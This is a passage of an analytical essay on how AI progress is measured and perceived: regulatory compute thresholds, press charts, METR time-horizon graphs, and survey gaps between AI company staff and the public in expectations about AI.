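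In a 2024 essay, Sara Hooker concluded that existing compute thresholds were shortsighted and likely to fail. She argued that nobody can predict which abilities will appear at a given amount of compute. Developers can also improve a finished model with better prompts, tools or more inference compute, none of which adds to its training compute. Hooker recommended thresholds that change as the field does and an index that combines compute with other signs of risk.

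At the time, the main American threshold was in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which required companies to report on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The lower threshold reflected the fact that the same amount of compute can pose very different risks in different fields. Hooker pointed out that no released model had yet reached the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

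In the same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that scored about as well as OpenAI's o1 on the AIME mathematics exam. DeepSeek built it on V3, which uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

V3's training compute was a third of the European threshold of 10^25, and the reinforcement learning that turned V3 into R1 did not add enough to reach it. The presumption would therefore not have covered R1, which was close to the best models of its day in mathematics, although the Commission could still have added it by a separate decision.

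Anthropic's disclosure that most of its 2026 models took less than 10^26 FLOP to train is a more serious problem for California. Some of those models advanced the frontier, yet SB 53 does not class them as frontier models. Anthropic publishes detailed safety reports anyway, but a less careful company with equally efficient methods would not have to. The European threshold of 10^25 FLOP is ten times lower, so it probably still covers these models.

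The thresholds also become outdated as methods improve. If efficiency grew sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a developer could have matched GPT-4 three years after its release with about 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the European threshold.

How useful a compute threshold is depends on why a model is dangerous. If the main risk comes from abilities that no model has had before, regulators can stop watching GPT-4's abilities once they are common. In earlier work, Heim, Konstantin Pilz and Nicholas Brown argued that the developers with the most compute will usually discover new abilities first, which gives everyone else some time to prepare. But a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would be just as dangerous after better models appeared. A compute threshold can delay the spread of such models only until someone finds a way to train them with less compute.

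Both sides of the dispute have therefore gained some support. Compute is still the only proposed measure that regulators can use before training begins, and a regulator that can demand the real figures does not have to rely on outsiders' guesses, which were poor for Claude. Hooker was right that the relation between compute and capability would change, since R1 and the recent Claude models competed with the best systems of their time using comparatively little training compute.

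Heim later co-wrote a study for the Commission that recommends regular reviews of the threshold. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) also proposes that developers notify regulators when they commit the resources for pretraining. Bertuzzi (2026) reports in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that by April 2026 the Commission still hadn't promised to update the threshold, although experts and EU governments had asked it to. Tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 FLOP within months.

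No single compute threshold can track both the growth of the largest training runs and improvements in efficiency. A higher threshold would spare providers whose models are no longer among the most advanced, but it would also exempt more efficient models. If the Commission had raised the threshold to 10^26 to keep up with the largest training runs, most of the 2026 Claude models would have fallen outside the presumption.

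The European Commission (2025) has published studies of other criteria, including benchmark results and the number of people a model reaches. One proposal sets the threshold on a single measure of capability that combines scores from several benchmarks. The lack of a true unit of capability matters less here than in forecasting, because a regulator only needs to know whether a model ranks above or below the threshold. But a model can't be tested until it has been built, and the tests become less useful over time. OpenAI's proposed limits on pretraining loss would account for better methods but not for reinforcement learning.

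Another option is to regulate developers instead of individual models, as California's revenue test already does in part. Kaplan's account of research at Anthropic suggests that a company's total compute is a better guide to its abilities than any one training run. If so, a law could cover every model from a company above a certain size. Like a threshold for training runs, this would miss small companies that make a breakthrough.

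### Charts in the press

*4 Charts That Show Why AI Progress Is Unlikely to Slow Down* (Henshall, 2023), a TIME article from August 2023, uses compute as a sign of AI progress. It describes progress as "predictably driven" by compute, data and algorithms. It first compares the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, which took about 700,000 operations to train, with GPT-4, which took an estimated 2.1 × 10^25, or 3 × 10^19 times as many. That ratio does not measure how much more capable GPT-4 is than the Perceptron, which could tell whether a card had a mark on its left or right side.

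The article's figures for data are even harder to interpret. It reports a rise from six data points for the Perceptron to about a billion for Meta's LLaMA, more than 160 million times as many. Meta's paper gives at least a trillion tokens for each version of LLaMA, which would make the rise a thousand times larger. Both multiples show rapid growth in data, but they don't measure how much better the models became.

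Henshall had evidence that models had improved, such as results in Go, image recognition and business-school exams, but weaker grounds for forecasting that AI would continue to progress at "breakneck speed" for at least a few years. The forecast was based on the view of Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, that spending on compute would continue to rise and researchers would find ways round a shortage of text. Growing inputs are a good reason to expect better models, but a forecast about speed also requires the returns on those inputs not to fall too far. Henshall reports Sevilla's remark that researchers had found no diminishing returns from larger models, although the scaling laws do imply diminishing returns.

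The forecast still came true, partly because of reinforcement learning and long written reasoning, which the article did not mention. But a reader who used the article's compute chart to work out when progress would slow could have been badly misled.

Two years later, some journalists made the reverse inference. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many users found it disappointing. In the New Yorker article *What if A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, the computer scientist Cal Newport argued that the gains from larger models had faded and that training after pretraining was a weaker substitute. The first claim fits OpenAI's later loss figures, which were nearly flat in that period. But the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index kept rising through November 2026. People who treat pretraining as the whole of machine learning can wrongly conclude that AI progress has paused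 when only the scaling of pretraining has.

By early 2026, METR's chart of time horizons had become more famous than any chart of compute. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) reports that optimists used it to argue that AGI was close, people worried about AI safety used it as evidence of coming disaster, and chief executives changed their companies' strategies. As the article points out, the chart does not measure how many jobs AI can replace or how likely it is to take over.

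In February, MIT Technology Review published an article by Grace Huckins that called METR's time-horizon graph "the most misunderstood graph in AI". Sydney Von Arx, a member of METR's staff, told Huckins that people were reading too much into the graph in several ways, a remark the journalist Derek Thompson also quotes. One common mistake is to read the vertical axis as the time a model can work alone. Another is to ignore the uncertainty. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at just under five hours, with a 95% interval from less than two hours to more than 20.

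The growth rate can also change when one report summarises another. Newsroom America, summarising a later MIT Technology Review article, writes that the original plot showed task lengths doubling every four months. In its original report of March 2025, METR put the doubling time since 2019 at seven months, and the faster rate applied only to the most recent models. Over two years, task lengths would grow about 11-fold if they doubled every seven months and 64-fold if they doubled every four. The four-month figure is close to METR's later estimate for the period since 2023, so it may be the better basis for a forecast, but it is based on fewer years of data.

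People also extend the chart to lengths that METR has not tested. METR (2026) warned in January that different reasonable extrapolations could give quite different trends. All its tasks are self-contained, whereas most work that takes people months requires them to collaborate, so a time horizon of several years would be hard to interpret. METR also says it can't give the 99% time horizon that a cautious employer might want, because it would need about 300 very different tasks of each length, almost none of them faulty. If 2% of the tasks were impossible because of design mistakes, even a perfect model would score 98%, and its measured 99% time horizon would be zero.

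Naam compared such extrapolations with what companies report about their own work. At an 80% success rate, time horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 times as long as those on Google's internal tasks. The time horizons in *AI 2027*, a widely read 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, are more than 110 times as long as those at either Google or OpenAI. The comparison shows that applying one trend to all of AI is risky. METR may still have measured its own tasks correctly, because office work can be much messier than those tasks.

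Transformer's *Against the METR graph* argues that the chart's tasks are unrealistic, that its human timings come from a small sample of METR's own professional circle, and that it is popular partly because it fits what many people already believed. The problems with the tasks and timings could make the reported hours wrong without necessarily changing the doubling time.

Later coverage was more careful. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review's November article examined how far progress on tasks that a program can check carries over to work that is harder to judge. Models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. METR had found none of the models' work on designing evaluations useful, but the newest models had still risen from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. Newsroom America's headline, which says that AI gains "lag on judgment",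 does not mention that improvement.

### What people mean by "AI"

People who understand "AI" differently will interpret a chart labelled "AI progress" differently. In 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked 2,000 Americans which of several products used AI, automation, machine learning or robotics, randomly assigning each person one of the four terms. Among those asked about AI, majorities named virtual assistants, driverless cars and social robots. Most did not think that Google Translate, Google Search or the recommendations on Netflix and Amazon used AI, although all of them used machine learning.

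The word seems to have made people think of machines that talk or move. Someone with that picture of AI would have missed one of the largest improvements of the 2010s, when neural networks made machine translation far better. In December 2022, the Pew Research Center asked 11,004 American adults to pick out the uses of AI in six everyday examples, such as spam filters and product recommendations. Only 30% got all six right. Both surveys came before most people had used a chatbot. People may now be making a similar mistake by treating chatbots as the whole of AI and forgetting about robots or protein design.

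People judge an automated system differently depending on what it is called. In two studies, with 397 and 622 participants, Markus Langer and colleagues (2022) changed only the name they used for automated decision systems, with terms including "algorithm", "artificial intelligence" and "computer program". The name affected how complex people thought the systems were and how much they trusted them.

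Thomas Kosch and colleagues (2022) tested how being told that a system uses AI affects people's expectations. They asked people to solve word puzzles and falsely told some of them that an adaptive AI system would help. Those people expected to do better, and they still thought so after finishing the puzzles. The description alone had raised their opinion of what the software could do.

The label can also put people off. In experiments by Mesut Cicek and colleagues (2024), participants read descriptions of products such as televisions that were identical except that some included the words "artificial intelligence". Those who saw the words were less willing to buy. People may therefore want a product less when it is called AI, even if they expect more from it. None of these experiments measured how fast people think the whole field is moving, so they help more in explaining why someone overrates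 a single product than why someone expects AGI soon.

### The gap in expectations

In August 2026, Anthropic surveyed 10,980 American adults through the polling company Morning Consult, and 1,334 of its own staff. It asked when AI would be able to match a skilled professional at each of eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery, whether or not anyone used it for that task. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, but 91% of staff and only 39% of the public expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, *The AI expectations gap*, 2026).

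The two percentages are not fully comparable. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a detailed Korean summary, explains that the public could answer "don't know", that 12% to 21% did so, depending on the question, and that the analysis left those answers out. If the same range applies to the Nobel question, only about 31% to 34% of the public surveyed gave a definite yes. Staff could skip questions but had no "don't know" option.

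The share of people who say yes is also different from the probability they have in mind, so a modest difference in belief can produce a very large difference in a survey. If all the staff thought the chance was 60% and all the public thought it was 45%, every member of staff could answer yes and every member of the public could answer no. The public's answers may also change quickly. When Morning Consult repeated the question with 7,613 adults in September, the 39% had risen to 44%, the largest change on any question.

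Staff and the public also differed about their own work: American workers expected AI to be able to do 28% of their job by 2030, on average, and Anthropic's staff expected 75%. Both answers could be right, because they concern different jobs. Much of the work at an AI company is programming, where models have improved fastest, while the public includes nurses, builders and cooks. Staff who generalized from their own experience to the whole economy would be too quick to infer progress in AI from progress in machine learning, while a cook who concluded from kitchen work that AI was hardly advancing would underestimate its progress.

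Experience with the tools probably matters as well. Among adults who use AI at work, 26% say that it cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less, compared with 59% of Anthropic's staff. Sacher and colleagues also found that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own job expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about the consequences. However, people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company, and many employees own shares in the company they work for, so their answers are better evidence of what insiders believe than of what will happen.

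A Nobel-level discovery is a poor test of general AI. In 2024, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of Google DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts the shapes of proteins. The network can't hold a conversation or write a program, and its training took about a hundredth of GPT-3's compute. Someone can therefore expect another prize-winning result from AI by 2030 without expecting AI to become general or training runs to grow.

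### Overrating and underrating progress

Confusing compute, machine learning and AI leads people to overrate progress in some respects and underrate it in others. Readers who treat time horizons on software tasks as a measure of all work will expect too much of AI in jobs that need judgement or manual work. Those who take a disappointing model release or a pause in pretraining as a sign that the field has stalled will underestimate progress. Specialists can also do this, as Cotra did when forecasting time horizons for 2026.

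People's opinions of what AI can do now depend on the task. In late 2025, Anthropic surveyed 51,993 Americans, including people who didn't use AI, for the Anthropic Public Record. Three-quarters judged AI as good as or better than people at research, but only 44% thought so of service and support, according to oracore.dev's *Anthropic's survey turns AI anxiety into policy*. The first figure is reasonable if "research" means finding and summarising information, but the public overrated AI if it means deciding what to investigate, since the best models were still little better than chance at choosing between research proposals the following year.

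Public distrust of AI doesn't show that people underrate what it can do. In Pew surveys published in 2025, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of the public thought that AI would have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. Pew's Eileen Yam told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that many people fear AI will weaken human abilities and escape control. Someone who expects AI to become very powerful may be more worried for that reason.
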